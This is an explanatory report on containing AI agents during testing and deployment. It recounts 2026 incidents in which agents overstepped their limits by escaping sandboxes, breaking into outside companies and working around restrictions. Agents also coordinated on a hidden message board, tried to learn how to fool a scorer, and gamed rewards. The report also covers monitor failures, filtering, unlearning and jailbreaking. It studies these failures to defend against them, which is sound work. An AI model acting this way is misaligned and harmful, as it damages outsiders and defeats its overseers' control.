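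Those results are now out of date. In July 2026, as Anthropic notes, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. The test also showed that each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A sandbox's rating therefore means little unless it is reported with the attacking model and its computing budget. Anthropic asks its outside testers to repeat the exercise for each new model. The model first examines the sandbox's configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

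### Should dangerous tests have internet access?

A strong sandbox may also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in cyber evaluations because real attackers use the internet. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario" (report carried by Claims Journal). AISI, which had allowed internet access in its own cyber tests, described this as common practice.

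The opposing view is older. For a generation, technology firms have isolated their sandboxes so that software under test can't harm anyone else. Anthropic now asks that cyber evaluations run without internet access by default. It considers exceptions case by case, depending on whether testers can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its permitted scope.

Testers who seal the sandbox may underestimate a model. An agent that could look up a newly published flaw might break into a server that it could not break into otherwise, and a developer who saw only the result of the sealed test might release the model with weak safeguards. A badly designed sealed test can also make an agent more likely to try to get past the barrier. Anthropic warns that when a task is impossible, for instance because the target is offline, agents often look for other ways to complete it.

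If testers open the sandbox to the internet, the system can affect people who never agreed to take part in the test. Testers also lose some control over the experiment because websites change between runs, which makes it harder to compare two models.

Irregular has a commercial interest in realistic tests, and its own environments were involved in the incidents. However, it had left internet access on by mistake, so the incidents are weak evidence about access that a tester plans and supervises. Irregular also gives no figures for how much a model's score falls without the internet. The benefit of access remains uncertain until someone runs the same tests with and without it, while the harm to outsiders has already happened. Sealed tests also tend to underestimate a model, and a developer can allow for this by assuming that the model is more capable than its score indicates. For now, these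 considerations favour sealed tests by default, with exceptions that the tester has to justify.

Testers can partly solve this by putting copies of real websites inside the sandbox. The agent can then search for information without reaching anyone outside, although the copies take work to build and go out of date. Singh and colleagues include realism and containment among the conditions a test must meet before its results can support a claim about deployment, so more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

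### Who sets up the sandbox, the vendor or the customer?

Outside testing, it is often unclear whether the company that sells an agent or the company that uses it is responsible for isolating it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documentation of sandboxing or virtual machines for only 9 of its 30 products, mainly coding tools and agents that operate a web browser. For 7 of the 13 business platforms, it found documentation of safety settings that customers could configure, but none of sandboxing. Some vendors may isolate their agents without documenting it, but customers can't rely on undocumented isolation.

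Businesses that build their own agents on HubSpot's Breeze platform, for example, decide which actions need a person's approval. The index points out that HubSpot cannot foresee every use and that the customer cannot inspect the model. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent leaves less to the customer because it works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, with limited network access.

Customers often have little evidence that a vendor's controls work. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) reports on a rating scheme that accepts only public evidence, and its findings suggest that most vendors' technical evidence for their controls is weak. Whether an agent could execute tools explained 76% of the variation in how much damage it could do, more than the vendor's reputation or any single defence. The rating's publishers advise companies to buy only agents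 with documented and tested sandboxing. A company that runs an open-source agent itself has no vendor to ask, and Pirch and colleagues found that operating such agents safely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration.

All of this assumes that the customer wants the barriers to work. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them, but they were ready to use only if the company running the model cooperated. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

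## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

The organisations whose AI agents reached other people's computers in 2026 all wanted their barriers to work. At OpenAI, agents got through a barrier that engineers had tested. In Irregular's tests, nobody knew the barrier was missing, and at AISI the testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells to customers, also took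 part.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, in a sandbox without internet access. The sandbox had one opening, a package service called Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. The service had its own internet connection, and all the agents shared it.

The early signs came in May, during training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May but couldn't open the online files it needed. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package service, and failed. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the service, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team saw some of this at the time,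 but the leaders of the later security response did not know about the board or understand its importance.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network, and advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

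The next day, agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet through another flaw in Artifactory, previously unknown. They found passwords and keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into the company. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's own network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

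Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of its own role among the technical report's main revelations. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's internal systems started the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and linked the agents to the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its agents' involvement publicly on 21 July.

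OpenAI had disclosed another escape a day earlier. In that case, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the company paused an unreleased model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

### Why the agents kept going

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some were probably impossible because the target flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI had also given many agents a very large reasoning budget, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe the sandbox and find the board. Training had made the problem worse, because in some runs agents had earned rewards after breaking into parts of their environment that they had no permission to use.

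OpenAI invited two outside groups to study the agents' behaviour: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that there were roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

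Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier, and the attack did not improve their scores.

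Some agents recognised the problem but carried on. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to its goal. Another hesitated until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part. Their judgement limited some of the damage, but with hundreds of agents at work, it could not stop the attack.

The investigation is good evidence about how the agents behaved, but it has limits. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They accepted no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning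 and collaboration*, adds that the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs was out of scope. The public has only OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

### The open connection at Irregular

Models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broke into outside organisations, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic has given the most detailed account of what its own models did.

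Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a flag on an invented company's network. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

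In one exercise, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

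Nobody noticed any of this when it happened. Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April. Neither of the first two affected organisations Anthropic reached had detected the activity. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that the first search had missed. A wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

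Irregular traced the developers' disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes several scenarios with the same open connection. Withdrawing one scenario is enough if the fault is confined to it, but an open connection makes every test on the same infrastructure suspect.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it regarded the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing was real. In September it reported rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model's behaviour hardly changed, and it backed off only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that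 the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that the model was reckless about possible harm.

Of the other two models, Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

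### Tests with internet access, and Anthropic's October report

AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The agents had internet access by design, so they exceeded the scope of their task rather than breaching a technical barrier. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse filters off, took the other two.

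In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help with what was really an attack. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the agents' attempts failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI itself discovered the activity, which had been going on for up to three days, and contained it within about an hour.

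In October 2026 Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, which took two months to be detected and reported. The incidents were not confined to hacking tests, which shows that an agent can also work around restrictions while doing ordinary work.

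### Broken barriers and missing ones

| Case | What happened to the barrier | Known harm to outsiders | Who noticed, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents got through a permitted service | Servers breached, code and data copied | Hugging Face within five days, OpenAI after nine |
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | The connection was open by mistake | Data and credentials taken, some records deleted | Anthropic, after up to seven months |
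| AISI's cyber test | Testers had opened the connection on purpose | None known | AISI, within about three days |
| Anthropic's October report | Claude mostly worked around restrictions | Minimal, according to Anthropic | In the Philadelphia case, about two months |

A missing barrier is easier to find than a flaw in a working one. Before each of Irregular's tests, someone could have tried to open an outside website from inside the sandbox. The attempt would have succeeded, and the test could have been postponed. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path in advance would have helped. Missing barriers also seem to be common. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of its unreleased models and found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a breach of outside systems. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach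 forbidden outside resources.

A simple connection test would not have protected OpenAI, because its sandbox did block direct internet access. In July, agents used a flaw in Artifactory that even its maker did not know about, but agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory in May and taken control of it in June. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about, then connected Artifactory to the same kind of test again. The incident was therefore partly a failure to act on earlier warnings, even though the barrier was working when the tests resumed.

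The agents also behaved differently across the cases. At OpenAI, they pooled their discoveries and worked around defences for days. In Anthropic's incidents at Irregular, each model worked alone and mostly used basic methods. A developer who hears only that "a model escaped" can't tell whether they need a better sandbox or need to look for a setting that nobody checked.

### Why one failure in 10,000 is too many

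Irregular's figure of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations is consistent with Anthropic's first review, which found harmful activity in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

That sounds reassuring until you count the runs. If each run has a probability *p* of failing and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the results are:

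| Number of runs | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 5,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A tester who ran 5,000 simulations for each of three models would more likely than not have at least one failure, and one failure can mean a break-in at a company that never agreed to take part in the test.

The last row also shows how hard it is to demonstrate safety by testing. If a sandbox fails once in 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. In a trial of 1,000 runs, the tester would usually see no failures.

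Real runs are not fully independent. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first review attacked the same company because they shared a scenario with the same unlucky name. When failures cluster like this, the chance of having none is higher than the formula gives, but any failure is more likely to come with others. OpenAI's message board was a more extreme case, because an agent that found a way out could tell the rest. There, the formula gives at best the chance of a first escape, not how far it will spread.

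The rate also depends heavily on the test. AISI's agents took unsanctioned action in about one run in 12, roughly 800 times Irregular's upper limit. But AISI used different exercises and deliberately allowed internet access, and most of the unsanctioned actions came from one model. Testers therefore can't assume that a failure rate from one set-up holds in another.

### A warning shot or a run of human mistakes?

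OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", a sign that capable agents can now get around technical controls and do dangerous things nobody asked for. A week after the disclosure, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used the same phrase in *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026). The paper argues that the underlying problem is alignment, which researchers do not know how to solve, and that more capable models will make similar failures more harmful. It calls for mandatory incident reports, government oversight of models that companies use only internally, and more money for the US government's AI testing centre. One of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, says this might be the last such warning.

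Others see ordinary carelessness and good marketing. The legal scholar Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes, not that AI went rogue. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's announcement was primarily publicity and secondarily an admission of fault. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during tests is a matter of "basic control measures".

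Plenty of evidence supports the second view. People at Irregular left the connection open. People at OpenAI set impossible tasks, turned off safeguards and let a suspicious run continue in June. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software that customers get could cut its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. A company can also benefit from describing its product as alarmingly powerful.

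The abilities are real, despite the objection about hype. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. Misconfiguration does not explain the OpenAI case well either, because the agents found and combined flaws that human engineers had missed. It explains only part of the Irregular case, where an open connection made the attacks possible, but Mythos 5 continued in reruns with stronger signs that the harm was real. Klonick and CNAS both wrote before Anthropic published its first report and before the detailed accounts of the OpenAI case appeared.

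Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seem ready to accept the attack's implications. Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the complaint has some merit. Requiring only correct settings would have done little about the previously unknown flaws at OpenAI, and alignment research alone would not have closed Irregular's connection.

How urgent this is depends partly on how many other models can do the same. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-weight ones, to catch up soon. AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, still trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. In a separate comparison, AISI put two other recent open models four to seven months behind. If that gap holds, a developer's internal safeguards give other organisations only months to strengthen their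 own defences. California has already sued OpenAI, and the European Commission has questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What each organisation changed

OpenAI rebuilt its barriers so that a single failure should no longer allow an escape. High-risk code from models now has to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one in the sandbox and one in the wider computing cluster. The company removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that agents can still reach. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these barriers regularly.

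OpenAI has also extended its monitoring. Before July, it had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text a model produces while it works through a problem, but it did not run them on the tests involved in the incident. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or evaluated with tools. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company improved its monitoring methods after studying this incident, and they may be less effective in a different one.

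An alert is of little use if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did on 27 June. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so the rule would have called for a pause if somebody had classed it as that severe. OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown automatic.

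AISI responded in a similar way, with a pause, tighter internet controls and live monitoring. Irregular went further, according to Semafor, by cutting internet access for every model it tests, and it will not restore access until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular also plans to check the invented names in its scenarios before each run, because someone can register a matching web address at any time.

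Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It has since added its classifier for escape attempts and set conditions that outside testers must meet before testing unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI's policy is less strict because it still allows live web pages to be fetched for some research, if the company approves the case and the same security controls apply.

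The two companies' results on monitoring also differ. OpenAI found that monitors reading the chain of thought were very effective at spotting what had happened in July. Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents, and they missed the worst one. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation can repeat the model's mistake, so it is safer to check the model's actions as well.

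Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both paused some training and slowed some releases. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Neither company has stopped developing more capable models. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, with much wider access than it had at OpenAI.

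## Can a system be contained by limiting what it can do?

Capability restriction tries to change a system's skills, its willingness to use them, or its means of acting. Better barriers alone would not have made OpenAI's agents less skilled at hacking or less willing to attack a stranger's servers. To restrict capability, developers can alter the model itself, put checks and instructions around it, or limit its tools and permissions.

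### Filtering the training data

A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from that collection before pretraining. To check whether the filtering worked, researchers test the model on that subject and on others, then measure how much retraining it takes to teach the model the removed subject.

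In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered pretraining data to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data, they picked out documents containing at least two terms from a list, then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed all the documents picked out, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The two-step filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

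Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test for this knowledge, while random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the remaining questions, and no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

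The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. The retraining still took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The text they used and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

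Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An agent with web search could find such passages itself, although its user could usually find them too.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead of removing whole documents, so that more of the harmless text was kept. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They measured how well each filtered model predicted medical text, and then how little computing an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. For the largest models, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the token-filtered model, and about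 1/30 of that used to train the document-filtered model.

An attacker can retrain the model directly on medical text, so the 7,000-fold figure does not mean that an attack would take 7,000 times the effort. The effect grew with model size, which is promising, but frontier models are far larger than any in the experiment. However, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal.

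Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, such as laboratory methods, but it has worked poorly for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. The incidents of 2026 involved both hacking skills closely related to ordinary programming and a tendency to ignore limits, so a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably not have prevented them.

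### Removing knowledge and training refusals

Developers use unlearning to try to remove knowledge from a trained model. They supply one set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and another containing knowledge to keep. A common method called RMU adjusts the model's weights so that the first set produces random-looking activity inside the model, while the second produces the same activity as before. If it works, the model fails tests on the unwanted subject and still passes tests on other subjects.

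Those tests can be misleading, because a little retraining often brings the knowledge back. Developers of unlearning methods often report that their methods withstand retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack the same methods, even the best fail after several hundred training steps, and many fail after dozens. O'Brien and colleagues found that retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one method, so a customer adapting the model could remove the safeguard by accident.

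Filtering is harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder is uncertain. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to undo token filtering as to undo RMU, an unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much to undo document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for document filtering, though its models, subjects and unlearning methods were all different.

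Unlearning can nevertheless cover a weakness of filtering. Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that Wikipedia text undid, stopped models from using a dangerous passage in the prompt. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best overall, but no model could withstand an attacker who retrained it and also supplied the passage.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without removing the knowledge it would need to answer them. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, then count how many new harmful requests it refuses and how many harmless ones it refuses by mistake. Users can often get around refusals by rewording a request, which is known as jailbreaking.

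Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering medical content out of a model's training data makes it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions while answering others. The token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more non-medical questions. The document-filtered model refused non-medical questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious disease.

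### Classifiers and instructions around the model

A developer who runs a model as an online service can also check what goes in and out. A classifier scores each request, draft reply or proposed action, and the service blocks anything above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones, so a classifier's success rate means little without its false alarm rate. Rathi and Radford note that attackers have also found easy ways past these classifiers.

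OpenAI found that the classifiers it uses for customers would have flagged its agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym as unsafe. It also tested a feature of Codex, its coding agent, in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the Hugging Face incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

Giving the system instructions takes even less effort. An operator can put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before everything the user types. After the incident, OpenAI reported that attacks fell more than a hundredfold when it replaced the short, generic prompts it uses for research models with the system prompt and harness that customers get.

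That is a large effect for a measure that takes so little effort, but a ratio doesn't show how many attacks remain. If half of all runs had included an attack, a hundredfold drop would leave 50 attacks in every 10,000 runs. If 1% had, it would leave one. The prompt and the harness also changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. OpenAI's technical report refers to the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, so the set-up is unclear too.

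The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall this far. It designed the test after the incident, around behaviour it already knew about. The result does not show how the same agent would behave in another job, or after reading encouragement from another agent.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues propose reducing the risk of losing control of an AI system by managing three things outside the model. The deployment context is the system's job and the setting in which it works. Affordances are the resources it can use to affect the world, such as an email account or a command line. Permissions determine what it may do with those resources. For example, an agent might have access to a social media site but permission only to read posts.

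Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent access to the code for its website. The scheme would lead the shop through questions like these:

| Part of the scheme | What the shop asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | What is the job, and what else could break if it goes wrong? | The agent fixes bugs in the payment page. Approved changes go live at once, so a bad one could stop all sales. |
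| Affordances | Which resources does the job need, and what else could the agent do with them? | It needs the code, a test machine and a package server. It does not need email, customer records or a way to open cloud accounts. |
| Permissions | What is the least it must be allowed to do? | It may read the code and propose changes. It may not approve them, alter the automatic checks or give itself more access. |

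The answers would change if the same agent worked on the code an AI company uses to train its models. Stix and colleagues suggest treating AI research as a high-stakes context, alongside military uses and critical infrastructure, where a malfunction could do severe harm and spread before people could respond. They would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

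The hardest part is working out everything a resource makes possible. During the Hugging Face incident, agents proposed a change to one of the company's private code repositories. Nobody accepted the change, but proposing it set off an automatic process that ran the agents' code. The shop requires a person to approve every change, but that approval would come too late if the shop's automatic checks worked the same way. Those checks would need their own sandbox.

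Unneeded permissions are another danger. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to make a post on a simulated social network show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time and earned a reward. If the browser had run with ordinary rights, the agent could not have changed the time that way.

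A company can measure how well its restrictions work by having testers try to get the agent past them and by counting how many of its normal tasks the agent can still finish. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at set intervals and whenever the risks change. They expect the scheme to help now and in the near future, but to weaken over time. Companies will want to give more capable agents more freedom, and a future system might persuade people to grant it more access or find a way around the limits.

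### Skills that serve both attack and defence

If the shop also wants the agent to find security flaws, the agent needs much the same skills as someone breaking into computer systems. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate harmful abilities from useful ones when the two are so closely linked.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could filter sensitive knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. This suits facts that fit in a document, but it would probably help less with hacking, which depends on general skill at reading and testing code. Permissions look more useful for hacking, because the shop can let its agent attack a copy of the shop's own website and block connections to other sites.

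### Testing with the safeguards off

If a model refuses a hacking task, the tester learns little about its hacking skill, so OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its blocking classifiers. Some models have few safeguards to remove. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

Restrictions on the model are therefore weakest during training and evaluation, so containment at those stages depends more on isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly assigns sandboxes to the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal deployment, and protection against misuse to public release.

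But testers may not need to switch everything off. They want to see whether an agent can break into its assigned target, and telling it to leave all other computers alone need not interfere with that. The hundredfold result suggests such instructions are worth keeping. Running the same tests with and without them would show whether they lower the agent's measured skill.

### What open weights change

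Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers or system prompt, and can give it any tools they like. According to Casper and colleagues, people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

A developer also can't take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, so it was able to go back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

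Ansari found that retraining removes the restrictions inside a model but not necessarily those on the platform that hosts it. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for its customers can still check their requests, but nobody checks the requests of a person who runs the model at home.

Data filtering holds up best after a model is released because every copy lacks the filtered knowledge. But Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. How much protection filtering gives therefore depends on the attacker. An amateur might still fail for lack of suitable training text, while a well-funded group could pay experts to write it.

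Developers could measure this before release by retraining their own models as an attacker would. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing so.

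## How does staged deployment work?

A developer can widen access to a model in steps, and stop if a check goes badly, as long as it hasn't published the model's weights. OpenAI has described most of these steps for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026.

### From training to open weights

Staged deployment starts while the model is still in training. The developer tests partly trained versions and smaller trial runs to learn how fast the model's skills are growing and whether it is picking up bad habits. OpenAI used smaller runs this way before continuing its largest planned run, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August. A developer can abandon a run and return to an earlier saved version, but it can't undo what an agent did to someone else's computer during the run.

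Training remained risky even after OpenAI had rebuilt its barriers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards, describes an escape on 20 September. An agent in a training task found a faulty setting in the system that translates web names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Its central off switch now stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, though most of the delay in September came before anyone gave that instruction.

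Evaluation comes next, although developers also test models during training. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model might have seen the answers in training, so the company built a second version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra also did well on that version, and used two previously unknown flaws. Results like these help the developer decide whether employees may use the model and with what protection. Testers can reset a simulated network afterwards, but they can't reset a real one that the agent has reached.

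During internal deployment, the developer learns how the model behaves in ordinary work. The models OpenAI's employees use can reach the internet, the company's chat system, its source code and its internal infrastructure. Before granting this access, OpenAI runs an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Some of the tests replay past tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a simulation with more than 54,000 such tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

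A company can withdraw a model from its employees, but code the model has written stays in the company's systems until someone checks or replaces it. OpenAI put one model back into internal use with new monitoring after it had taken unwanted actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier cases, the monitors caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of those, the model found that a resource was missing and tried to log in to other employees' machines without a good reason.

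Selected outside testers may find faults that the developer missed. OpenAI has third parties test its most capable models, and it reviews alerts from internal use before deciding on a public release. OpenAI can cut off a tester's access as long as the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but the tester keeps any attack methods learned from the model.

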